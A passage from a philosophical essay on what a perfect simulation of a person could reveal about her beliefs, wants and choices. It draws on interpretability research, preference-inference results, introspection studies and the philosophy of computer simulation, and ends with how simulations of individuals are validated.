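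Jonas and Kording also used what they called "classic" methods, and newer ones may do better. Artificial neural networks are a good place to test them, because researchers can read and change every number inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's language models answers short prompts. The team built an approximate copy of the model out of units that are easier to interpret, and named the units after the kinds of text that activated them. When the prompt concerned the capital of the state containing Dallas, units for Texas helped produce the answer "Austin". When the team replaced them with units for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This goes well beyond what Jonas and Kording achieved with the chip, because the team could name a part and then check the name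 by replacing the part. But the method gave a satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it revealed only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Training a decoder

Researchers can also look for a particular belief without first understanding the whole brain. They do this with a decoder, a formula that takes a brain state and gives an answer such as "she believes it" or "she doesn't".

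Suppose they want to know whether Ada believes that the green button unlocks the door. They run the simulation 1,000 times with different notices on the wall, some clear and others smudged or contradictory. In each run they record the firing rates of her neurons, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, one second before she presses a button.

Next, they label each recording. They might pause the run, ask the simulated Ada whether green unlocks the door, and use her answer as the label. Or they might use her behaviour, and count her as believing that green unlocks the door if she presses green when she wants to leave.

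They then fit the decoder to 800 of the labelled recordings. A simple decoder calculates a score,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and answers "she believes it" if the score is above zero. A computer adjusts the weights, w₁ to wₙ, and the constant b until the answers match the labels as well as possible.

Finally, they must test the decoder on the other 200 recordings, because a formula with thousands of adjustable weights can match 800 labels by coincidence. They also need to compare the result with a simple guess. If 120 of the 200 labels are "she believes it", a decoder that always gives that answer is right 60 per cent of the time, so scoring 62 per cent would be unimpressive.

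The test can still favour the wrong decoder if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 test runs, Ada doubts the notice but claims to believe it because she doesn't want to offend the person who wrote it. A decoder that perfectly detects what she believes would disagree with the labels in those 40 runs and score 80 per cent, while one that perfectly predicts what she is about to say would score 100 per cent. The researchers would then choose the second decoder, and its perfect score would make them confident that it detects her beliefs.

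Random errors in the labels do less harm. If the researchers mishear one answer in ten, regardless of what Ada believes, the mistakes don't consistently match any pattern of neurons. With enough runs, the decoder could still find the right pattern, and might be more accurate than its labels.

Taking the labels from behaviour has similar problems. If Ada presses green because she likes the colour, the researchers will record a belief about the door that she may not have, and the decoder may learn to detect her liking for green instead.

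A decoder can also pick up something that accompanies the belief. In most runs, Ada believes that green unlocks the door when she has just read a clear notice, so the decoder may be detecting only that she has read one. To check this, the researchers could add runs in which she reads a clear notice and a colleague then tells her that it's a prank.

They could also change the simulated brain to raise the decoder's score and see whether Ada becomes more likely to press green. If she does, the pattern the decoder found affects her choice. But the pattern could be making her want to press green without changing what she believes about the door.

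### Many aims behind the same behaviour

Aims pose a further problem, because an observer could know everything that Ada would do and still be unable to tell what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A reward function, R, says how much the agent wants each outcome. A planner, p, is the rule that turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes the agent's mistakes and biases. A pair fits the agent's behaviour, π, if

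p(R) = π.

Suppose Ada always presses green. Two accounts predict this. In the first, she likes green and chooses well, so R gives green a value of 1 and red a value of −1, and her planner picks the higher value. In the second, she likes red and chooses badly, so R gives green a value of −1 and red a value of 1, and her planner picks the lower value.

Ada may instead want nothing and press green out of habit, or she may want only to do whatever she in fact does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function fits an agent's behaviour when combined with some planner, because the planner can ignore the rewards and produce the behaviour anyway.

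Watching Ada in more situations doesn't help an observer work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, as a perfect simulation of Ada would show. Even then, if she avoids the green button when there is a wasp on it, she may dislike being stung and choose well, or enjoy being stung and choose badly.

Someone who only wants to predict Ada can use any of these accounts, since they all lead to the same forecasts. The online essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting people from finding out what they want in order to satisfy it, and the accounts differ greatly on what would satisfy Ada. Suppose a friend is choosing between a green scarf and a red one for her, and the scarves have the same values as the buttons. If the friend picks the colour Ada dislikes, she gets −1 instead of 1,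 a loss of 2. If the friend tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whichever colour she likes, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever someone does without knowing the agent's reward function, there is some possible reward function for which the expected loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

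### Why the simplest account doesn't settle it

Most people would say that Ada likes green, because the alternatives are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this response by measuring an account's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program has to be in a reasonable programming language, because for any account, someone could invent a language that expresses it in a single character.

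By this measure, "she likes green and picks what she likes most" is about as simple as "she likes red and picks what she likes least". The same is true for any agent, because reversing both its wants and its planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. One of the two programs might be a few characters shorter, but which one could depend on the programming language.

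The account on which Ada wants nothing is also very simple. Its program contains the shortest program for her behaviour and a statement that nothing has any value to her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account would be longer because it would have to describe her biases in detail. For example, psychologists have found that thinking about irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of Ada would have to give the size of each such effect on her.

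This last argument is less convincing. A realistic account may be long, but every program that reproduces a person's behaviour may be long too. If Ada's wants and biases produce what she does, the shortest program for her behaviour might calculate them. The account on which she wants nothing would then contain the same program plus a little more, making it slightly longer than the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann call most of their case here qualitative and present its conclusion as a conjecture. But the objection doesn't help to decide between Ada's real wants and their exact opposites, because the accounts that give her one or the other are about equally long.

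They found much the same result with measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each of the strange accounts has one extremely simple part.

People still judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, such as that people usually choose what they like. Given that assumption, we can infer that Ada likes green. The assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the simulation.

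### Whether looking inside reveals her aims

So far, the observer has used only Ada's behaviour. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Stuart Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed the answer would be no, unless someone also had a way to work out which beliefs and preferences correspond to a brain state.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already given a slightly more hopeful answer, using a game of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one other hand could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has bet as though he holds it. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that she will probably lose.

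If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This only works if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is her estimate of that chance, and a brain has no such labels.

A researcher could work out some of the labels by tracing causes. Suppose a group of Ada's neurons becomes active when she looks at the green button, and this activity makes her arm move towards it. The neurons might register how much she likes what she sees, or how much she dislikes it if some fault in her brain sends her arm towards things she dislikes. Now suppose the same neurons also become active when she eats after a long fast and when she smiles, and that their activity makes her repeat whatever she has just done. Anyone who still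 thought they registered dislike would have to say that Ada dislikes eating when she is hungry and smiles when she is displeased.

That account still fits the facts, so the researcher still needs assumptions after looking inside, but they can be safer ones. "Hungry people usually like food" is much harder to doubt than "Ada chooses colours well". Looking inside could also provide evidence against the idea that she presses out of habit, if it showed her brain comparing the two buttons before she moved.

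If Dennett is right that people can have desires without a matching structure in the brain, there may be no single part of the brain from which to read a desire.

### Asking the simulated Ada

The researchers could simply ask her. They could add the sound of a question to the air in the simulated room and read her reply from the vibrations near her mouth. If they then rewound the run, the question would have no effect on what she did next. (Whether the simulated Ada feels anything when she answers is a separate question.)

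If a person says "I like green", she may like green, or she may like red and misdescribe her own tastes. Assuming that people are usually right about themselves rules out the second explanation. That assumption is safer for some questions than for others, and "Why did you press green?" is one of the riskier ones.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, virtually all denied that it had made any difference. Ada's buttons also have positions, so she could be wrong in the same way about why she pressed one.

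Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people usually can't observe why they reacted as they did, and instead infer a plausible cause. In one of their studies, students read an emotional scene from a novel, with or without certain passages. The passages made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Students who had read the passages nevertheless said the passages had made the scene more moving, and students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. The readers' explanations were apparently no better than an outsider's guess. On this view, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible, so Ada would probably be right if she said she had avoided the green button because of the wasp.

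Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses in their evidence. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better. Some participants may also have been right that something else influenced them more, or may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Critics add that Nisbett and Wilson never properly defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests.

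In a later experiment, people explained choices they hadn't made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 13 per cent of the 354 such trials, and in no more than 26 per cent by any measure. Their explanations were as confident and detailed as those for their real choices, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al. 2010), a later study using jam and tea, shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

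These experiments show that people can give sincere and fluent explanations that can't be true, but not that most explanations are like that. Some participants in the photograph experiment gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so they evidently remembered something about their real choice. Choosing between photographs of strangers also matters little to most people, who might notice more if they cared about the result.

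Reports about present feelings may be more reliable than reports about causes, but they can also be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people who were afraid of snakes heard what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before an electric shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sound wasn't their heartbeat, but they didn't report less fear. A decoder trained on recordings of these people's brains, labelled with their own reports of fear, might have missed whatever made them braver.

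Some psychologists have more confidence in what people say about their own minds. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their opponents, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, as typical of how polarised the subject had become. Ericsson and Simon defended reports that people give while doing a task, when they can say what is on their minds without having to explain it. The researchers could therefore ask the simulated Ada to think aloud as she decides, although speaking might change her decision.

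Researchers could also check the simulated Ada's explanations in a way that is impossible with a living person. In the stocking study each person chose only once, so Nisbett and Wilson could show that position had influenced the group, but not which people it had influenced. Suppose the green button is on the right, and Ada says she pressed it because she prefers green. The researchers rewind to a moment before she looks at the wall, swap the colours, and run the simulation from 1,000 slightly different starting states. If she presses red in 900 runs, she was mostly choosing by position, and her explanation was wrong. If she presses green in 900, her explanation was probably right.

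## Whether the output counts as evidence about the agent

Swapping the colours and rerunning the simulation tests Ada's explanation only if the real Ada would behave as the simulated one does. The original forecast depends on the same assumption. When the simulated Ada presses green, the user learns the result of a calculation, but wants to know what the real Ada, who hasn't acted yet, will do. Philosophers disagree about what justifies inferring one from the other. Some compare the simulation to an experiment, others to an argument or a scientific instrument, and each comparison suggests different grounds for trusting it.

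### Simulations as experiments

Scientists often call their simulations "numerical experiments". In 2001 Steve Norton and Frederick Suppe argued that this is literally true, and that simulations can teach us about the world because they are experiments. Their account, as Winsberg explains in *Simulated Experiments* (2003), requires maps between the computer, the model and the target, similar to the order-preserving maps in Beisbart's account of prediction. If the maps hold, researchers can learn about the target by experimenting on the computer, much as engineers learn about a mechanical oscillator by studying an electrical circuit that obeys an equation of the same form.

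Winsberg objects that this account assumes what the user wants to find out. If the computer mimics Ada, experimenting on it will obviously teach us about her, but the user needs a reason to think it mimics her. Winsberg borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, in which someone claims that a painting can serve as a mirror as long as the sitter holds one posture. A mirror lets us work out a person's posture without looking at the person, whereas a painting does so only if we already know that the two postures match. The simulation would be like the painting if the user could tell that it matched Ada only by watching her press the button.

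In 2009 Wendy Parker defended a different version of the claim, in which researchers experiment on the computer as a physical object. They put the machine into a starting condition, let it run and observe what it does. Parker thinks anyone who ignores the physical machine will misunderstand when to trust its results, because hardware can fail.

Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, replies that people experiment on something only if they intervene on it and observe it to learn how it reacts. Suppose a researcher submits the simulation of Ada to a computing network, which assigns it to one of its machines and sends back the word "green". She doesn't know which machine ran the simulation or what happened in its circuits, so she has hardly observed the machine. Hardware failures can affect the output, but that doesn't make the run an experiment, because they can also corrupt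 a stored document, and opening a document isn't an experiment on the computer.

Beisbart also imagines a mathematical genius who could carry out every step of the program in her head within moments, with the same kinds of error as a computer. Her forecast of "green" would be as good as the computer's, although nobody had experimented on anything. This seems right, and it suggests that the physical machine matters only because it might make mistakes. Even if Parker's claim were true, it wouldn't settle the question about Ada. Parker accepts that researchers need a further justification for any conclusion about the target, so after an experiment on the computer they would still have to show that its result applies to Ada.

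### Why a run is not an experiment on Ada

The run isn't an experiment on Ada herself, because nobody intervenes on her or observes her while the program runs. Beisbart adds what he calls the over-control argument, which starts from Kant's comparison of an experimenter to a judge who makes witnesses answer questions. The judge learns nothing from a witness if the question already determines the answer. Similarly, the assumptions needed to set up an experiment must not imply its result.

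In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested whether the Earth moves relative to the ether, the substance then thought to carry light. Their assumptions about the apparatus left the answer open. Anyone who simulated the experiment would have to assume an answer, perhaps without noticing, and the result would follow from that assumption.

The doctor who gave the simulated Ada a sedative has the same problem. Suppose his simulation tracks neurons, and the programmers model the drug as making every neuron fire less readily. If the real drug makes some neurons fire more readily, no run will reveal it, but injecting the real Ada with it might. A particle-level simulation could do without that assumption about the drug, but it would still need laws of physics, and no run could show by itself that those laws were wrong.

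One might object that simulations often surprise the people who run them. *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke 2014) describes a case from Avida, a simulation in which small self-copying programs compete for computer memory. Researchers wanted a population that couldn't adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a test environment and killed the mutants that did better. The population kept adapting anyway, because the programs had evolved to perform worse when given the test environment's inputs and so survived.

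Beisbart replies that a result can follow from the assumptions even if nobody foresaw it. Scientists usually trust a simulation's output because they trust its assumptions, which makes sense only if the output follows from them. The economist Mary Morgan thinks models can surprise researchers, but only experiments can also "confound" them, by producing behaviour that their theory can't explain. The Avida result was only a surprise in her sense, since the researchers could trace it to the program's rules.

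Beisbart still thinks that many simulations model experiments. When researchers move the simulated red button nearer and rerun the program, the change stands in for an intervention on the room, and reading the output stands in for watching Ada. The original forecast resembles an experiment much less, because the user has to start from Ada's actual state and so isn't free to change anything.

### Simulations as arguments

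In 2012 Beisbart argued that a simulation can be set out as a deductive argument. Ada's would look roughly like this:

1. Ada and the room are now in state x₀.
2. Their state changes according to the rule f.
3. Applying f repeatedly to x₀, until ten seconds have passed, gives the state x_T.
4. In x_T, Ada has pressed the green button.
5. Therefore, Ada will press green.

The computer supplies only the third premise. The first comes from the scan, the second from physics and the fourth from the readout. If all four are true, the conclusion must be true.

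Setting out the forecast this way also shows how doubts about the premises affect it. Suppose the user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the starting state is wrong in a way that matters, a 1 per cent chance that the rule is, and a 2 per cent chance each for the calculation and the readout. The chance that at least one premise is wrong is at most their sum, 15 per cent, even if the errors are related. The probability that Ada will press green is therefore at least 85 per cent. It may be higher, because she might press green even if a premise is wrong.

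Beisbart and John Norton extended this view to Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers. A single run depends partly on chance, but researchers try to keep the random variation too small to affect the answer they want. The earlier forecast of a 93 per cent chance of green fits this pattern, because the assumptions about Ada's possible starting states imply a percentage, which the runs estimate.

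This seems the best account of what the user is doing because it separates the parts of the forecast that need support, but it doesn't support them. The third premise is especially awkward because the user has to accept it without checking the calculation.

### Simulations as instruments

Alvarado argued in 2023 that simulations are scientific instruments, not models or experiments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a simulation has to run to represent anything, whereas a model can exist as a written description without ever being run. Like a microscope, a simulation is also only one part of the experiment or study in which researchers use it. If he is right, people should decide whether to trust a simulation much as they would a new microscope, by testing and adjusting it.

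Other philosophers think less is necessary. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled, other things being equal, to rely on their senses and on what others tell them without first proving that these are reliable. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended his approach to simulations, arguing that the experts who build them and the mathematics they use already deserve trust. John Symons and Alvarado reply that trust in mathematics doesn't automatically extend to the person or machine doing it. We still want to check how well a particular accountant applies the rules of arithmetic, even though we trust the rules. Complex simulations also tend to combine new parts in new ways. The simulation of Ada would be newer and more complex than any existing one, so there is a very strong case for testing it before relying on it.

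The comparison with instruments has a limit. A thermometer in Ada's room gives a reading because the room's temperature affects it, but her press can't affect the forecast, because the forecast comes first. Her state at the time of the scan leads to the press through her body and to the forecast through the scanner and the computer. The simulation is therefore more like a barometer used to predict a storm. The forecast will be right only if the program's rules carry the starting state to the same choice as the processes in Ada's body, so anyone who treats the simulation as an instrument still relies on the premises of the argument.

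### Whether experiments are better evidence

Many scientists and philosophers think that experiments are better evidence than simulations. Francesco Guala and Morgan attribute this advantage to shared material. The participants in an economics experiment are people, like the buyers and sellers outside the laboratory, whereas a simulated market resembles a real one only formally. Morgan writes that researchers can learn more from an experiment because the "world and experiment share the same stuff".

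This is a good argument when people know little about how something works. Parke agrees that it makes sense to test a new combination of drugs on mice, or better, on human volunteers, before relying on a computer simulation of the body. If the doctor's sedative were new, he would probably learn more about its effect on Ada from a trial on volunteers than from a simulation.

Shared material is much less useful for predicting which button Ada will press, because a stranger with the same kind of brain may prefer red. Parker replies to Guala and Morgan that the two systems need to be similar in the relevant ways, and that sharing a material is only one way to be similar. For example, a simulation based on the best models of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

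Parke goes further and argues that we learn nothing about how good a study's evidence is just from whether it is called an experiment or a simulation. She illustrates this with an experiment that Richard Lenski's team began in 1988. The team founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell, and by 2010 the populations had evolved for more than 50,000 generations.

In three of the laboratory populations, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold after 10,000 generations. The researchers concluded that the same might happen in wild *E. coli* and the closely related *Salmonella*. The similarity between the laboratory and wild bacteria supports this inference.

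In one of the experiment's populations, average cell size stayed the same for 300 generations, grew by more than 25 per cent over the next 100, and then stayed the same for another 300. The team suggested that rare, beneficial mutations might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. That suggestion depends on whether the extinct populations lived in stable conditions and had few beneficial mutations, not on whether they physically resembled bacteria.

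Different questions about Ada also call for different evidence. A study of other people could show how quickly her arm corrects a wrong movement, because her arm works much like theirs. Whether she will press the button that unlocks the door depends more on what she wants and has read, so a simple model of a person who wants to leave might predict it better than a study of strangers. Her liking for green may depend on her own history, which neither the study nor the model would include.

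Sherrilyn Roush argued in 2018 that when researchers have a suitable question about the world and don't yet know the answer, an experiment is a better way to find it than the corresponding simulation, other things being equal. Her argument doesn't appeal to shared material. It is plausible in the sedative case because the drug will have its actual effects on the real Ada whether or not anyone understands them, while the simulated drug can only have the effects that follow from what the programmers put in.

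Roush accepts that other things are often not equal, since an experiment may be impossible or wrong. Her argument applies well to the question of how the sedative affects Ada, provided it is safe for her. It doesn't help with the forecast, because the only way to observe that particular press is to wait for it. It also doesn't help with replaying the same moment with the red button nearer, which only the simulation can do.

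### Whether simulation raises new problems

Eric Winsberg thinks knowledge from simulations has three features that philosophers of science had neglected. It is "downward", because researchers start from an accepted theory and work down to a particular case. It is "motley", because the result also depends on approximations, programming tricks, hardware and guesswork. It is "autonomous", because researchers often use simulations where they have few observations to compare with the results.

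*Simulated Experiments* gives the example of a shock wave that passes through bubbles of gas. The programmers begin with accepted equations for gas flow that leave out viscosity and heat conduction. Important effects near the shock occur on scales too small for the simulation to represent, so the programmers add assumptions they know to be false. The program therefore contradicts part of accepted theory, so that theory can't be the only reason to trust the result.

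The simulation of Ada would have all three features. It starts from the laws of physics, but it also depends on where the programmers draw the boundary of the room and what they assume about her blood sugar. Nobody can compare the forecast with her press until it is too late for the forecast to be useful.

Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, reply that none of these features is new. Physicists have long combined theory with approximations and convenient falsehoods in models they can solve with pencil and paper, such as the model of an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Frigg and Reiss also point out that the features can't explain why a result is trustworthy, since certain economic models of booms and recessions have all three, yet economists don't generally regard them as reliable.

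Winsberg replied to Frigg and Reiss that he had never meant the three features as a justification. These features are facts that any account of why people should trust simulations must explain. He also argued that the combination of all three was new. Whether this makes simulation philosophically new matters little to someone who wants to know about Ada, but Frigg and Reiss concede one new difficulty that directly affects her case.

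If people solve a model exactly and without mistakes, a wrong prediction shows that something is wrong with the model. If the simulation of Ada wrongly predicts "red", the fault could be in the model or in how the computer approximates its equations. A correct prediction is also harder to interpret, because two errors may have cancelled out. Suppose the programmers set Ada's blood sugar too low, which makes the simulated Ada slower, but the program's long time steps make her quicker. The simulation might be right every time in an ordinary room but fail when Ada has just eaten.

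For this reason, Frigg and Reiss want to keep verification separate from validation, even if researchers can't always do them separately. Verification is checking that the program solves its equations accurately enough, and validation is checking that the model fits the target. Winsberg replies that programmers sometimes choose equations to compensate for errors in the calculation, so the "right" equations may not be the ones that describe the target best.

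Winsberg suggests that simulation techniques earn trust gradually, as laboratory instruments and procedures do. If a method of approximating the motion of fluids has worked in many earlier studies, researchers have some reason to use it again. This reasoning would support the parts of Ada's simulation that programmers had borrowed from successful projects, but it would give less support to the simulation as a whole, which nobody had used before.

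### Relying on a calculation nobody can follow

In 2004 Paul Humphreys named another difficulty, epistemic opacity. He later defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. It is "essentially" opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, interpret the relevant elements as the steps that justify the result. A person has to be able to see these steps and check them in a reasonable time. Someone who understands a computer's circuits could do this for a tiny program that displays "hello world", but nobody could do it for Ada's simulation, which needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ time steps. Even checking one every second would take more than 600 million years.

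Julian Newman objects that good programmers can avoid opacity by dividing a program into modules that they can check and correct separately. Durán and Formanek reply that modules also create opacity, because they let programmers use a piece of code without seeing its details. Newman's advice would still help the builders find mistakes, but it wouldn't let anyone follow the whole run.

Durán and Formanek's solution, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computer simulation. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

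The user still needs some reason to call a simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek suggest four:

- verification and validation;
- agreement between differently built simulations;
- the successes and failures of earlier simulations;
- the judgement of experts.

They consider expert judgement weak by itself, and verification and validation stronger. As an example of agreement, they cite a comparison of two simulated epidemics in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented populations and their movements.

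If a particle-level simulation and a neuron-level simulation both predicted that Ada would press green, their agreement would make it less likely that the prediction came from a quirk of either program. But if both used the same scan, an error in the scan could make both predictions wrong.

Each of these reasons needs support too. For example, a simulation that requires random numbers isn't reliable if its random-number generator produces a regular pattern. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable processes, but they admit they can't say where the chain ends. This gap may not defeat their account, since most accounts of knowledge have trouble explaining where justification stops.

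Symons and Jack Horner point out that a program contains many instructions of the form "if this happens, do that", each of which can send the calculation down a different path. Just 27 independent choices of this kind create more than 130 million paths, far too many to test them all. Engineers can often estimate how many steel bolts in a batch are faulty by inspecting a sample, but Symons and Horner argue that this kind of estimate may fail for software, because errors aren't distributed regularly among the paths. A simulation might make a thousand correct forecasts in a dry room without ever running the faulty line that calculates how a fingertip slides on a wet button.

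Alvarado adds that people who rely on an instrument need to know how it fails, as well as how often it succeeds. If a simulation of Ada failed only when she was tired, an overall success rate of 95 per cent would give little reason to trust its prediction on a day when she hadn't slept.

Despite these objections, people can be justified in trusting a result without following every step behind it. Doctors rely on scanners that they couldn't build, and it would be odd to call all their beliefs about the images unjustified. The objections do show, however, that a simulation is reliable only for certain kinds of case. If it had predicted Ada well in ordinary conditions, that would justify relying on its next forecast about her in ordinary conditions. A good record with other people would help only if the simulation handled Ada as well as it handled them.

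### When the simulation is perfect by stipulation

Now suppose the simulation's starting state is exactly right, its laws are true and deterministic, and the computer and readout make no mistakes. Then all four premises of the argument are true, and Ada will certainly press green. Someone who knew this wouldn't become more certain by watching her.

But the premises can be true without anyone knowing that they are. Philosophers who discuss the example know that the simulation is perfect because they have stipulated it, which the people in the example can't do. Beisbart makes a similar point about experiments. He thinks a simulation can replace an experiment if people know that it reflects the intervention and the system's reaction faithfully enough for their purposes.

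The film studio described earlier had a file about an imaginary woman that happened to match Ada. If the match is perfect, and a laboratory has made an identical file by scanning Ada, both files correctly give "green". Before Ada presses anything, the laboratory has a reason to believe the result because it knows that its file came from a scan of her, while the studio has no such reason, although its file is just as accurate. The gambler who uses the studio's file does have a reason, but only because he has watched Ada press the same colour as the file day after day.

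The laboratory and the gambler therefore both depend on observations of Ada, but the laboratory also depends on observations of other things. Its engineers tested the scanner on other bodies to learn that it works, and physicists discovered the laws in the program by experimenting on the kinds of matter that Ada contains. Parke denies that experiments are always better than simulations, but accepts that people know how to make good simulations only because of what they have learned from observation and experiment.

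The simulation can still give people new knowledge about Ada, even though it involves no new observation of her. No one could have worked out "green" from the scan and the laws without a computer, just as few people can see at a glance that 8,051 isn't prime.

However, the simulation's output can't confirm the premises it depends on. The builders might be reassured if the simulated Ada breathes, keeps her balance and reads the notice sensibly, and alarmed if she falls through the floor, but they would be comparing her with what they already know about people and floors. If the real Ada then pressed red, they would learn from watching her that at least one of the four premises was false.

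## Testing the predictions, and telling the agent about them

If Ada presses green as forecast, the simulation may have been right only by chance. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust it has to plan the tests before seeing the results and hide the forecasts from Ada, since hearing one could change what she does.

### Checking the program and fixing the question

Verification comes first, because there is little point in comparing Ada with a program that calculates incorrectly. The programmers can test the program on problems whose answers they already know, such as how long a dropped ball takes to reach the floor. They can also halve the time step and run the program again. If the method's error should be proportional to the square of the step, halving the step should cut the error to about a quarter. If it doesn't, the code probably contains a mistake.

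With Ada, the programmers should compare the share of runs that end in green, which should stay about the same when they change the time step. Tiny differences grow so quickly that two individual runs with different time steps will soon differ in nearly every molecule, even if the program is correct. If 930 of 1,000 runs end in green with one time step and only 610 do with half that step, the forecast depends on the step and nobody should rely on it yet.

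These checks can all be done without looking at Ada, so a program could pass them and still accurately solve the wrong equations. To validate the simulation, the testers need a question about her that is precise enough to have a wrong answer. They might ask which button she will first push far enough to close its circuit, within ten seconds of a lamp coming on. They should also decide in advance on the readout, the number of visits and the score that will count as success. Suppose the real Ada presses green after 9.8 seconds and the simulated one after 10.4. Without a rule, people will call this a success or a failure depending on whether they like the simulation. Registering such a plan before collecting data is called preregistration.

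As with the decoder for Ada's beliefs, the testers should use only cases that played no part in building the simulation. This rule is easy to break by accident. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that imitated particular people. One test concerned the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option already selected for them. The imitations showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but failed to reproduce it in a newly designed one. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training text.

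### Severe tests

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Parker complains that much evaluation of simulations is "little more than side-by-side comparison" of their output with observations. She wants researchers to use what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A simulation passes a severe test only if its results would have been unlikely if the hypothesis being tested were false.

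Suppose Ada presses green on nine visits out of ten, and the simulation is right on 18 visits out of 20. A program that always printed "green" would do about as well, so the result is poor evidence that the simulation captures how Ada chooses.

The testers could instead return to the set-up in which a coin toss decides which button unlocks the door and Ada hears the result. A program whose output has nothing to do with the room will now be right about half the time. Its chance of being right on at least 18 visits out of 20 is

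(190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. This test would almost certainly expose the broken program. But it wouldn't expose the simple rule that Ada presses whichever button unlocks the door, which might do as well as the simulation. To find out whether the particles add anything, the testers need visits on which the rule and the simulation disagree, perhaps because Ada has hardly slept or has misheard the result of the toss.

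Parker also wants an account of the "canonical errors", the typical ways simulations go wrong, and a way to look for each. In an earlier example, the programmers set Ada's blood sugar too low and used time steps that were too long, and the two errors cancelled out. Halving the time step or testing Ada straight after lunch would stop the errors from cancelling out and reveal the problem.

Once the simulation does well in ordinary conditions, the testers can try unusual ones. They might put a wasp on the green button, then remove it and give Ada a mild sedative. It is better to change one thing at a time, so that if the forecasts fail, the testers know roughly where to stop trusting them.

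### Scoring against the agent's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice. If Ada fills in a questionnaire today and again in two weeks, and only 80 per cent of her answers match, it seems unfair to demand that a simulation match all of them. Researchers therefore often divide the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A simulation that matches 68 per cent of Ada's answers scores

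0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

Despite this score, the simulation is wrong about 32 per cent of her answers, not 15 per cent. The score can also exceed 1. Suppose that Ada, when asked her favourite colour, says "green" with probability 0.9 and "red" with probability 0.1, regardless of what she said before. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A program that always answers "green" will be right 90 per cent of the time, so it scores about 1.10.

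A more serious problem is that a program could score well without using any information about Ada. Suppose 66 per cent of her answers are also the commonest answers among people in general. A program that always guesses the commonest answer then scores 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.825, almost as much as the simulation. A better measure is how far the simulation gets from this baseline towards her own consistency:

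(0.68 − 0.66) / (0.80 − 0.66) ≈ 0.14.

By this measure, the simulation has covered only 14 per cent of the distance. If it did worse than the baseline, the result would be negative.

### Tests on a thousand people

Nobody has a particle-level simulation of a person to test. The largest tests of simulated individuals use language models, which read information about a person and then answer questions as that person might.

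For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans. A computer interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test, games and experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the full interview and told it to imitate that person.

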